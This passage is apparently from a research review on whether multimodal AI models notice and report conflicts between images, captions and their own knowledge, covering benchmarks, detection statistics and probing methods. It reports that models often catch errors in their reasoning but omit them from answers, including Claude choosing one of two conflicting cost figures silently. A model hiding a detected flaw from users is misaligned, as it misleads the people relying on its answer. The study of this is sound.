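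*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary request with a direct yes-or-no question. It used 272 contradictions from MMIR, the collection of altered web pages, slides and posters. On one product page, for example, the title advertises a MAC lipstick, but the table below gives the brand as Petansy. In the unprompted version, the model received a task that relied on the conflicting detail, and another language model judged whether the response pointed out the contradiction. In the other version, the model was asked whether the page contained a contradiction relevant to the task.

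The table also shows results for a separate set of 142 items in which the task refers to an object missing from the picture. For these items, the direct question was whether the object was present.

| Model | Contradiction, unprompted | Contradiction, direct question | Missing object, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.4% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 28.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 3.3% | 96.5% |
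| InternVL2.5-8B | 9.6% | 2.9% | 91.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8.5% | 39.0% | 31.0% |

The direct question tripled o3's detection rate but lowered Qwen's almost to zero. Response bias probably explains most of Qwen's result. The right answer was "yes" for every page, since all of them contained a contradiction, and "no" for the missing objects. A model that answers "no" to nearly everything would score close to 0% on the pages and close to 100% on the missing objects, as Qwen and InternVL2.5 did. These models' scores on the direct question understate their ability, since they pointed out more contradictions without being asked.

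Allowing models to object in the prompt also helped. Yan and colleagues added a general instruction to put correctness before compliance, and detection of contradictions rose by 12 points for both o3 and GPT-4o. When they required the models to ask a clarifying question, o3 raised the hidden problem in over 94% of all items and GPT-4o in over 96%. Every item was flawed, so the test could not measure how often the models would ask needless questions. But the models were clearly able to say what was wrong once they could no longer just carry out the task.

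### Conflicts within and across modalities

A model may fail to report that a caption contradicts a photograph because it never reports contradictions in its evidence, or because the combination of text and image is difficult for it. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) separated these explanations by presenting the same kind of conflict in three forms.

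The 500 photographs, with their questions and answers, came from VQA-v2, a dataset of questions about everyday images. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote a description that implied a different answer to the question. If the question asked what a person was doing, for instance, the description might say snowboarding when the photograph showed something else. The text-image pairs combined this false description with the photograph. For the text-text pairs, GPT-4o also wrote a description that agreed with the photograph. For the image-image pairs, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a picture of the false description. The answers depended on the evidence supplied, so stored knowledge was of little use.

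The models received two pieces of evidence and a question that did not mention a conflict. GPT-4o then judged whether each response revealed that the evidence conflicted. The models noticed up to about 90% of conflicts between two texts or two images, but the rate fell as low as 3% for conflicts between a text and an image. These two figures probably come from different models, because the largest drop Wu and colleagues report is 65 percentage points.

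All three models tested (GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian) did worse on text-image pairs than on pairs of texts or pairs of images. Poor vision can't easily explain this, since the models handled two images about as well as two texts. Text-only models showed a similar weakness with news paragraphs in English and Chinese. They detected conflicts within either language far more often than conflicts between the two.

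The scoring may have widened the gap. A response counted if it implied that the two sources suggested different answers, so a model could get credit by describing the sources one after the other without remarking on the conflict. Models may well do this more often with two pictures than with a picture and its description, which they can treat as a single account of one scene.

Wu and colleagues then varied the prompt. The standard prompt only asked the question. The "instructed" version also told the model to report any conflict it found. The "explicit" version asked whether the different pieces of evidence would give the same answer to the question. The added guidance improved detection overall, but neither change closed the gap, and text-image pairs remained the hardest.

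Every pair in the test conflicted, so the correct answer to the explicit question was always "no", and a bias towards that answer could explain some of the improvement. But a bias that applied equally to all pairs would not explain why text-image pairs lagged behind the others. Something about combining the two modalities makes conflicts harder to detect, even when the model is told to look for them.

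### An explanation from unequal attention

Wu and colleagues trace the gap to how a model divides its attention between the text and the image. The output of one attention head (one of many units that weigh the input in parallel) at step t is:

a_t = W_O Σ_j w_{t,j} v_j

v_j is the information at position j in the input, w_{t,j} is the weight on that position, and W_O is a fixed matrix that converts the result into the form the next part of the model uses. Because this is a sum, it can be split into a text part and an image part. Wu and colleagues measured the size of each part, averaged over all heads and layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text contributed more than the image.

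The attention weights come from raw scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If, to take an invented example, each text has a raw score of 5 and each image a score of 2, then two texts get half the attention each, and so do two images, but a text and an image together get 95% and 5%. The model can therefore compare two texts or two images easily, but when it compares a text with an image, it uses almost only the text.

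To test whether the imbalance causes missed conflicts, Wu and colleagues changed the weights directly:

new weights = softmax(log w + ε · 1_C)

The term 1_C equals 1 at the positions of the neglected source and 0 elsewhere, so a positive ε increases that source's share. In the invented example, an ε of 1 would raise the image's share from 5% to about 12%. This intervention improved detection by 18 points for text-image pairs and by up to 43 points for pairs in different languages.

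The 18-point gain came with the explicit prompt, which tells the model to compare the sources, so it is not evidence about unprompted detection. Like the other results with that prompt, it was also measured without consistent pairs, so a change that merely made the model answer "no" more often would look like better detection. This is plausible because when Chan and colleagues redirected attention in LLaVA-1.5, the model's tendency to answer "yes" also changed.

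The averaged measure is also rough. Wu and colleagues call it a proxy and do not claim that equal contributions would be best. In some layers of the text-only model, the Chinese paragraph contributed more than the English one, even though the model relied on the English paragraph in its answers.

### Training models to report conflicts

If models fail to report conflicts because their training included few of them, further training should help. Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 15,000 examples produced the same way as their test. Each example used the altered or the original caption with equal probability, so that the model would not learn to report a conflict every time. On the version of CLASH without answer options, detection rose from 0% to 76.9%, while accuracy on the original captions fell slightly, from 92.8% to 91.2%.

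LLaVA had learned to tell the two kinds of caption apart, not merely to object more often. Its d′ would be about 2.1 even if all its remaining errors on the original captions were false reports of a conflict. Training on the full set of 30,000 examples, before filtering, gave a detection rate of only 51.8%, so the quality of the examples mattered more than their number.

After this training, LLaVA's accuracy on other tasks fell, from 60.8% to 43.9% on OKVQA, which asks questions about images that require outside knowledge, and from 59.0% to 44.6% on GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes. Popordanoska and colleagues recommend mixing in other training data for a general-purpose model. The high detection rate may be specific to one-word changes made by Gemini, since the training and test captions came from the same source.

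*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* compares two ways of training models to object to false assumptions in ordinary questions without being told to look for them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded when another language model judges that they match the reference in meaning. Qwen2-VL-7B accepted the false assumption 48% of the time before training, 32% with fine-tuning, and 20% with reinforcement learning.

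A model could also reach a low rate by denying everything, because every test question contained a false assumption. Qwen2-VL-7B probably did not do this, since its scores on most of nine other benchmarks hardly changed. Reinforcement learning was less stable. After it, InstructBLIP gave long, repetitive answers and lost about three-quarters of its score on two of the other benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL without any examples of conflicts. They combined a text-only instruction and an instruction about an image into a single training example and had the model reply to both, so that it would learn to attend to both modalities at once. This doubled its detection of text-image conflicts and reduced the attention imbalance by 34%. Training on the same material as separate examples brought little improvement. The combined examples also raised scores on other difficult vision-language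 benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.4 points, whereas LLaVA's scores on OKVQA and GQA fell.

### Unprompted detection in newer models

In the most recent large test, *MMPCBench* (August 2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions, 284 of which contained a contradiction between the text and the image. The questions cover nine subjects, including mathematics, medicine and finance, and the prompts gave no hint of an error. A model got credit only if it explicitly said that something was wrong with the input, so using the correct figure without comment counted as a miss. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote. On a sample of 180 questions, they agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the response had flagged the error.

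| Model | Text-image contradictions flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.6% |
| Average of all 14 models | 30.7% |

These models are about a year old, and no published test of this kind appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Their detection rates vary widely, and general ability does not explain the differences well. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer contradictions than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which flagged 43.7%. Rewording the prompt without adding a hint changed overall detection by less than three points in the three models checked.

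GPT-5.1 and Doubao flagged few of the contradictions that they had written or confirmed when the test was built. One of three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Doubao) wrote each contradiction, and the other two had to confirm that it was a flaw of the intended type. When the same items were presented as ordinary questions, GPT-5.1 flagged 10.6% and Doubao 17.6%. The confirmations don't give a detection rate for the checking stage, because confirming a flaw of a known type is much easier than finding one and the researchers kept only the confirmed items. But they do rule out the explanation that GPT-5.1 failed to flag the contradictions because it was unable to recognize them.

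#### Flaws that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Five of the models produced reasoning that the judges could read separately from the final answer. Across all types of flaw, the reasoning identified 47% of the errors on average, while the final answer identified 28%. The final answer left out 46% of the errors that the reasoning had identified, with a range from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao.

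In one accounting problem, the text gives a company's direct labour costs as $35,000, but the table in the image gives $25,000. Claude noted the discrepancy in its reasoning, chose the figure in the text and calculated a total of $82,000. Its answer to the user presented $35,000 as the given figure and didn't mention the table's. The format may have encouraged this, because the question offered four totals, including the right one for either figure, and no way to object. On a sample of 120 questions, Claude left 27% of the errors it caught out of its answers at the lowest reasoning setting and 19% at the highest.

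Yan and colleagues found a similar gap with their altered pages. When they asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-4o identified the contradiction in its reasoning 37.5 percentage points more often than in its answer, and o3 did so 34.9 points more often. The smaller open models had almost no gap, which suggests they mostly missed the contradictions.

#### False alarms on sound questions

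Li and colleagues also tested seven of the models on 639 flawed MMPCBench questions and their sound originals, which most of these tests lack. The rates below cover all types of flaw, and the last two columns are calculated from them with the same formulas as before.

| Model | Flawed questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
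| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 1.9 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 1.9 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 1.7 | +1.5 |

Qwen3-VL flagged the most flaws, but its sensitivity (d′) was the lowest of the four models. Its threshold for flagging a question was low, so it also flagged nearly one in five sound questions. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing flawed questions from sound ones and had much higher thresholds. Their d′ values are less certain than Qwen3-VL's because they depend on very few false alarms. Gemini, for example, flagged only 8 sound questions.

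### Comparing asked and unasked detection

The gap between the average of 75% to 79% on MMKC-Bench's direct question and the 31% on MMPCBench does not show how much asking about a conflict helps. The first figure is an accuracy, which guessing alone would bring to 50%, while the second is a hit rate. The tasks also differ, since a model can answer "yes" on MMKC-Bench without explanation but has to raise the conflict without being asked on MMPCBench. The models and the material are different too.

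Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate depended heavily on the material. When the prompt told it to watch for errors, it detected 88.5% of the altered captions in CLASH but only 46.3% of the inconsistencies in the maths problems. That 42-point difference is larger than the 30 points it gained from the warning on the maths problems. A direct question does not guarantee a high score, since GPT-4o mini scored only 13.9% on the altered signs of SIGNPOST-Bench when asked directly. When Li and colleagues asked it only which country a photograph showed, it followed the misleading sign 56.8% of the time.

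Comparisons on the same items are safer, and they show that asking about a conflict often raises detection several times over. The exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the altered web pages, come from models that strongly tend to answer "no". Failing to mention a conflict when answering an ordinary question is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have found it. A good score on the direct question is also weak evidence that the model will warn a user.

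Much of the effect may come from a higher threshold for reporting a conflict. In MMPCBench, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 mini had d′ values of 1.7 to 1.9 without any hint, within the range of the models that answered MMKC-Bench's direct question. Their c values of 1.2 to 1.5 were higher than any in MMKC-Bench, where the highest was 0.9. These values are consistent with models finding flaws about as well when nobody asks but needing a stronger reason to mention them. The results of Wu and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because the weakness with text-image pairs persisted under direct questioning, where reluctance to volunteer an objection should matter less.

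MMKC-Bench already has the material to measure both effects. A tester could check whether the answers to its ordinary questions mention a disagreement, with both the altered and the original passages, and compare the resulting d′ and c with those from the direct question. If only c differed, the direct question would have made the model more likely to report a conflict whether or not one existed. If d′ was also higher with the direct question, the question would have made the model better at comparing the passage with the photograph or with what it learned in training.

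## Whether ignoring the evidence means missing the conflict

A model that disregards a false passage may have missed the conflict, or it may have noticed it and rejected the passage. Finding out which requires comparing the model's detection scores with its results on MMKC-Bench's other task, which uses ordinary questions.

### What the behaviour test measures

The model first answers each question without added evidence, and Jia and colleagues treat this baseline answer as its parametric knowledge. It answers again after receiving a false passage with its photograph. In the multiple-choice version, the four options are the answer expected from the model's own knowledge, the answers from the two false versions of the passage, and an unrelated answer.

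Three ratios, which add up to one, describe the second round of answers:

- The original answer ratio is the share that match the baseline.
- The counter answer ratio is the share that match the false evidence.
- The irrelevant answer ratio is the share that match neither.

The table gives the original answer ratio, then the counter answer ratio, for multiple-choice questions with one piece of conflicting evidence.

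| Model | Entity recognition | Entity knowledge | Visual semantic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.71 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.30 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.27 |

On average, every model kept its answer more often than it switched to the false one. They also did so when answering in their own words, although the average original answer ratios fell to between 0.43 and 0.56. With two false passages that contradicted each other, InternVL3 followed the evidence slightly more often than it kept its answer (0.50 to 0.46).

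The original answer ratio measures how often a model keeps its original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that was guessing may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the passage. To guard against such guesses, Lee and colleagues asked each question five times without evidence and kept only the questions that got five identical answers. Jia and colleagues don't describe a similar check.

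### What the two averages imply

The abstract of the MMKC-Bench paper concludes that models can recognise conflicts but "tend to favor internal parametric knowledge over external evidence". These are two separate findings, each about an average. Lai and Huang summarise them as one stronger finding, that models may prefer internal knowledge "even when the conflict is detected". That would require a model to flag the passage and keep its answer on the same items.

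Jia and colleagues don't report how the two groups overlap, but the averages set limits on it. Qwen flagged 87% of the misnamed subjects and kept its answer on 81%. Out of 100 such items, it missed 13. Even if it kept its answer on all 13, the other 68 kept answers must belong to items that it flagged. In general, if H is the hit rate and K is the original answer ratio:

max(0, H + K − 1) ≤ share both flagged and kept ≤ min(H, K)

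For Qwen, the share is between 68% and 81%, so failing to detect the conflict can explain at most 13 of its 81 kept answers, or 16%.

The same formula gives almost no information about InternVL3. The model flagged 44% of the misnamed subjects and kept its answer on 48%, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 44%.

Some "yes" answers are also lucky guesses. Suppose a model truly detects a share D of the conflicts and answers "yes" to the rest as often as it does to consistent items, at the false-alarm rate F. Then H = D + (1 − D)F, which rearranges to:

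D = (H − F) / (1 − F)

Qwen's false-alarm rate for misnamed subjects is 8%, so D is 0.86 and the lower limit falls only from 68% to 67%. The correction matters more for GPT-4o mini because it raises many false alarms. The table shows the smallest possible share of items that each model both flagged and kept, before and after the correction.

| Model | Entity recognition | Entity knowledge | Visual semantic |
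|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68% → 67% | 1% → 0% | 60% → 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% → 0% | 13% → 12% | 42% → 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% → 62% | 30% → 18% | 43% → 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% → 33% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 49% |

The stronger claim holds for most misnamed subjects with Qwen and GPT-4o mini, if both tasks used the same items. It has much less support for false facts about people and brands.

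The correction is approximate because it treats detection as all or nothing, but a model may have partial evidence of a conflict. The two tasks may also have used different false versions of an item, so a model might have flagged the name "Eiffel Tower" in one task and ignored "White House" in the other.

### The table that would settle the question

Jia and colleagues could replace these limits with exact figures by matching each model's two answers for every item. Excluding irrelevant answers, each pair has four possible results.

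| | Keeps its original answer | Follows the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the conflict when asked | Can detect the conflict and rejects the passage | Can detect the conflict but accepts the passage |
| Doesn't flag it | Apparently misses the conflict, and the passage has no visible effect | Apparently misses the conflict and accepts the passage |

InternVL3's totals for misnamed subjects fit two opposite versions of this table. It may have kept its answer on all 44 items it flagged and on only 4 that it missed, which would mean it rejects passages it recognises as false. Or it may have changed its answer on all 44 and kept it on 48 that it missed, which would mean it kept its answer only when it failed to detect the conflict.

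The most useful comparison would be between how often a model keeps its answer on flagged items and how often it does so on unflagged items. If the two rates were the same, the model's ability to detect a conflict would have no visible connection to its answer.

The model's answer alone isn't enough to assign an item to the right row. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web access told a user to buy a product labelled "Hawaiian Shirt for Men", although the picture showed an ordinary T-shirt. The recommendation followed the label, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o had detected the mismatch.

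### When keeping the original answer is right

Every altered passage in MMKC-Bench is false. When the passage calls the Opera House the Eiffel Tower and the question asks which building is in the image, a model that still answers "Opera House" is right, and its answer agrees with the photograph, which is also external evidence. The answer contradicts only the text, so describing it as a preference for internal knowledge over external evidence is misleading. The same applies to the gestures and facial expressions.

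The entity-knowledge items are the only ones in which the passage conflicts with the model's memory alone. Even on these items, the model is right to keep its original answer if it learned the fact correctly. A model that knew every fact and ignored every passage would have an original answer ratio of 1, the ideal result on this benchmark, but it would be useless for retrieving new information.

Jia and colleagues infer that vision-language models may not make good use of retrieved evidence. Testing this would require passages that are right when the model is wrong, such as a report of a recent election. They also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL kept their answers more often, which they attribute to a stronger influence of internal knowledge. Larger models may also recognise the subject better and so have better grounds for rejecting a false name.

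#### Birth years

Qwen's ratio of 0.50 for entity knowledge averages very different behaviour on different facts.

| Fact | Keeps its original answer | Follows the false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Person's date of birth | 4% | 96% |
| Person's nationality | 26% | 71% |
| Person's occupation | 93% | 5% |
| Brand's founding date | 3% | 91% |
| Brand's founder | 77% | 20% |
| Brand's main products | 96% | 4% |

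The other three models also usually followed false birth years, in 64% to 73% of cases. Jia and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of dates is fragile. Deferring to the passage may still be a sensible policy, even though the answers are wrong, because the false year 1974 is as plausible as 1971 and a reader with a vague memory of a date would normally trust a written source.

Jia and colleagues don't report detection scores separately for each kind of fact, so it's unclear whether Qwen detected these errors. Overall, Qwen flagged 51% of the false facts and kept its answer on 50%. It may have flagged the false occupations, founders and products that it rejected and missed the false dates that it accepted, or it may have flagged the dates and accepted them anyway.

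Jia and colleagues print two examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. In one, the model rejects a false name, and in the other, it adopts the passage's date instead of its own. The second example shows that the model can detect a conflict and still follow the false date, but two selected examples can't show how often this happens.

#### A standard for when text should win

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) propose a way to judge whether a model gives each source the right weight. The model should rely on a clear photograph over a caption that merely asserts otherwise, but on a clear caption if the photograph is badly blurred. They used everyday photographs, questions such as "What animal is shown in the image?", and captions that named a similar but wrong answer.

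For each item, they measured the log-odds (LO) of the caption's answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the image's answer. They did this with the image alone (I), with the caption and a blank image (T), with both, and with neither (∅). An ideal observer with two independent sources would add up their contributions:

LO(I,T) − LO(∅) = [LO(I) − LO(∅)] + [LO(T) − LO(∅)]

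Basavaraj and Chandel then estimated how much weight each model gave to the two terms on the right. The ideal weight is 1 for each, but all four models gave both sources less than that. LLaVA-1.6 gave the text 1.23 times as much weight as the image, while InternVL3-8B gave the text 0.68 times as much.

In MMKC-Bench, by contrast, false names swayed InternVL3 more than any other model tested. InternVL3 may recognise animals and colours more reliably than particular buildings and celebrities, which would make its behaviour in both tests reasonable. The comparison is rough because Basavaraj and Chandel ran a compressed version of the model.

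They also find that a model might seem to follow one source when it is favouring a particular answer. They paired each item with its reverse, so that if one had a picture of a cat and a caption about a dog, the other had a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer to both items, so it was not consistently following either the text or the image. MMKC-Bench has no reversed pairs, so some of its kept and changed answers could also come from a preference for particular answers.

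### Measuring detection and answers together

Two models have results on both kinds of test for the altered signs in *SIGNPOST-Bench*. When Li and colleagues asked which country a photograph showed, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sign 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini 56.8%. When asked directly about the conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected it 35.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 13.9%.

The calculation used for MMKC-Bench also gives a lower bound here. If both tasks used the same images, GPT-4o mini followed the sign and failed to flag the conflict on at least 43% of them. That minimum is about three-quarters of the cases in which it followed the sign, which favours the view that it missed the conflict. For Gemini, the corresponding minimum is only about 3% of the images.

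Li and colleagues also tested whether making a model more alert to conflicts improves its answers. In a structured prompt, they asked the model to identify the visual and textual clues, judge whether they agreed, and estimate the location. In a second prompt, they added a defence against misleading text. The location score is 100 for an exact answer and 50 for one 138 kilometres away.

| Model | Conflicts flagged | Location score | Median error |
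|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2% → 49.0% | 38.3 → 37.3 | 559 → 707 km |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% → 19.3% | 15.1 → 18.7 | 4,281 → 3,568 km |

Gemini flagged more than three times as many conflicts with the structured prompt as with the simpler question about agreement, but its locations became slightly worse. GPT-4o mini flagged fewer conflicts with the structured prompt, and its locations improved. Detecting more conflicts evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. Which of the two models flagged more conflicts also depended on the prompt.

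A poor location estimate doesn't always mean that a model accepted the false text, because a model that rejects the sign still has to work out the location from buildings and roads. Across the 20 models in the main test, only 6.5% to 20.1% of estimates were within 50 kilometres of the place named on the false sign.

A response that explicitly corrects the text shows that the model detected the error. Liu and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B corrected 22% of false textual assumptions and accepted 74%. Two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, corrected 63% and 62% but still accepted more than 30%. Whether a model detected the error remains unclear only for the assumptions it accepted.

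### The case that models miss the conflict

A model can keep its original answer without using the passage at all. Answering "What is the building in the image?" requires only the photograph, whereas the yes-or-no question requires comparing the photograph with the text. So even the 68% minimum for Qwen shows only that it could detect those conflicts when asked. It may never have compared the two while answering the ordinary question. The low rates of unprompted conflict reports are consistent with this, though models might also detect conflicts without reporting them.

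This explanation works less well when a model follows the false text, since the text must then have affected its answer. But the text may also change how the model interprets the picture, leaving less of a contradiction to notice. Lai and Huang looked for this effect in what they call contextual sycophancy, in which outside text overrides what an image shows. When they paired strange pictures with false sentences, GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, and the other five models did so in 14.2% to 54.3%.

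Lai and Huang point out that these rates measure which source the model follows, not whether it detects a conflict. They also split the task into two calls to the same model. The first call described the image, and the second answered the question using that description and the false sentence. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% when the first call included the false sentence and 84.2% when it didn't. The second call included the sentence in both versions, so the 20-point difference must come from the sentence's effect on the description.

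The effect was much smaller in four of the other models (3 to 9 points), and Kimi-K2.5 did worse when the first call left out the sentence. GPT-5.1 also had trouble with the pictures themselves, answering only 26.3% of the questions correctly without any text. In most cases, then, there was no correct answer for the false sentence to override, so its 92.0% is poor evidence that it read the picture correctly but answered from the text.

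### The case that models notice and answer otherwise

Failure to see the relevant detail is often a poor explanation for why a model ignores evidence in an image. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly from the image alone. When they added text supporting a different answer, accuracy fell to between 30% and 47%. Each model must therefore have changed from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 38% of the questions.

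Blurring the images made the effect more extreme. At the strongest blur, Qwen3-VL still answered 65% correctly from the image alone but only 3% when the conflicting text was present. An ideal observer would rely more on the text as the image became less clear, but not nearly that much when the image alone was still so often enough to answer correctly.

These results show that the models could see enough to answer, but not that they compared the image with the text. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) likewise limits its analysis to items that a model answers correctly in all five trials when the text is consistent with the image, which helps exclude basic perception errors. Responses in which the model identifies the contradiction before answering are stronger evidence that it made the comparison.

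The gap that Yan and colleagues found between reasoning and answers on contradictory pages also appears across all four kinds of flawed request in their test. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of the items, but its answers mentioned it in only 17.7%. So on at least 23% of the items, the reasoning identified the flaw and the answer left it out. These omissions don't establish that the model chose the wrong source, because an answer that used the correct information without mentioning the flaw would also count as an omission.

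A model may still answer incorrectly after a hint points out the conflict. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) examines models that produce conflicting clues about an image as they reason. With a hint about the conflict, accuracy was 81.8% when the correct clue came last and 66.6% when the wrong one did. The researchers inspected 200 cases in which the answer was still wrong after a hint. The hint had usually identified the disputed detail correctly, but in 89 cases the model kept the wrong clue. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often hints fail overall.

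#### Blank images and conflicting instructions

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) measured noticing and acting separately for each item, though with black images instead of false passages. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions each. They counted a model as registering the black image if a statement such as "The image is completely black" became at least 4.5 times as probable per token. They then checked whether the image affected the probabilities of the model's next words and whether the model invented an answer.

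| Result | Share of the 9,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Doesn't register the black image | 5.6% |
| Registers it, but the image has little effect on the output | 18.6% |
| Registers it and the output changes, but the model invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Registers it and declines to answer or reports the problem | 47.8% |

By their counts, only about 12% of the invented answers came from cases where the model hadn't detected the black image. In the third-row cases, 80% of responses gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. But models probably miss a larger share of the conflicts in MMKC-Bench, because a misnamed building is much less obvious than a missing picture. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) reports a similar gap for misleading premises, based on measurements of models' internal states.

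The gap also appears without images. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), language models were told to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, they mentioned at least some tension in 96% of responses and said outright that the personas were incompatible in 33%. During ordinary tasks, those figures fell to 50% and 7%. Inability to recognise the conflict therefore can't explain most of the failures to mention it, although the models may not have considered the incompatibility until someone asked.

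### Item-level results from text-only tests

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published equivalent of the item-by-item table. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions, each with a document supporting a wrong answer. It used only questions that all five had repeatedly answered correctly without the document. Each model wrote a short justification before choosing, and another language model judged whether the justification flagged the conflict.

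The models flagged about a third of the conflicts. In every model, flagging the conflict was strongly associated with keeping the correct answer. The most common failure was "silent adoption", in which the model followed the document without flagging a conflict. "Flagged adoption", in which the model flagged the conflict but followed the document anyway, was less common and appeared most clearly in the Gemini and Qwen models.

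Luo, Rath and colleagues interpret silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict. But in their results, Gemini and the two open models flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so in some of the silent cases the model may have noticed the conflict and not reported it.

The association also doesn't prove that detecting a conflict keeps a model from following false text. A convincing document could make a model both less likely to detect the error and more likely to follow the text. The psychology results fit this explanation, since models followed the documents for those questions most often and flagged them least.

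If flagging a misnamed subject were unrelated to keeping the original answer, InternVL3 would do both on about 21% of items (0.44 × 0.48). If the same positive association holds for vision-language models, the overlap would be larger, and InternVL3 would be able to detect the conflict behind more than 44% of its kept answers. It could then detect the conflict more often when it ignored the passage than when it followed it.

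Qwen's birth-year items would be a good test of this association. Qwen followed the false year 96% of the time, so if the association holds, it should flag few of those passages when asked directly. If it flagged most of them, it would be accepting dates that it could recognise as contradicting its own knowledge.

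## What the model's internal states show

The behavioural results set an upper limit on how many conflicts a model could have detected, but they can't show what happened inside it while it answered an ordinary question. Models with public weights, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, provide more direct evidence because researchers can record the numbers a model computes while answering and change them to see how that affects the answer.

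In the language model, every image patch and every piece of a word has its own vector, or hidden state. A model of this size has about 30 layers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. Within each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next word.

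### Three methods

#### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states from one layer. To test whether a layer contains the colour of an object, they run the model on many pictures, save the hidden state h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for one colour and close to 0 for another. (The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.) They then try the probe on new pictures. The usual score is the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in *HalDec-Bench*, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

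A high probe score shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict the label, but later layers may not use it, and the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the label. A low score doesn't prove the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

#### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer:

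logit of answer a at layer ℓ = LN(h_ℓ) · W_a

Here, h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LN is the model's last normalisation step, and W_a holds the output weights for answer a. The result shows which of two candidate answers would score higher if the model stopped at layer ℓ.

This method needs no training, but an earlier layer may not store information in the format the final step uses. The method also tracks only the answers the researcher picks. A higher score for "Opera House" than for "Eiffel Tower" at layer 15 doesn't show that the model has compared the photograph with the passage.

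#### Activation patching

Patching changes a model's hidden states, whereas probes and the logit lens only read them. A researcher might run a model on the Opera House photograph with the original passage and save its hidden states, then run it with the altered passage but replace some hidden states with the saved ones. If the answer changes, the replaced states carried information that affects the answer. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that patching tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Ablation, which removes the component, tests whether it is necessary.

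If a researcher replaces all of a layer's hidden states with those from another run, the rest of the run becomes a copy of that other run, because each layer works from the hidden states of the layer before. The answer then becomes the other run's answer whichever layer the researcher chose, so the result doesn't show where the deciding information is. Only replacing a single position or component can show that.

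#### Different readings of the same pictures

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) compares a probe, the logit lens and the model's own answers on 448 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an original and an edited copy that lacks an essential part of an object. The table shows how well each method separates the edited pictures from the originals in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
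| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.92 |
| Logit lens, last four layers | 0.65–0.75 |
| The model's immediate answer | 0.82 |

A researcher who used only the logit lens would conclude that the model had less information than its answers reveal. The probe does better than the answers. Under the usual assumptions, its AUC corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0, compared with 1.3 for the immediate answer. Some of that advantage could come from the probe learning to recognise traces of the editing that are unrelated to the missing part.

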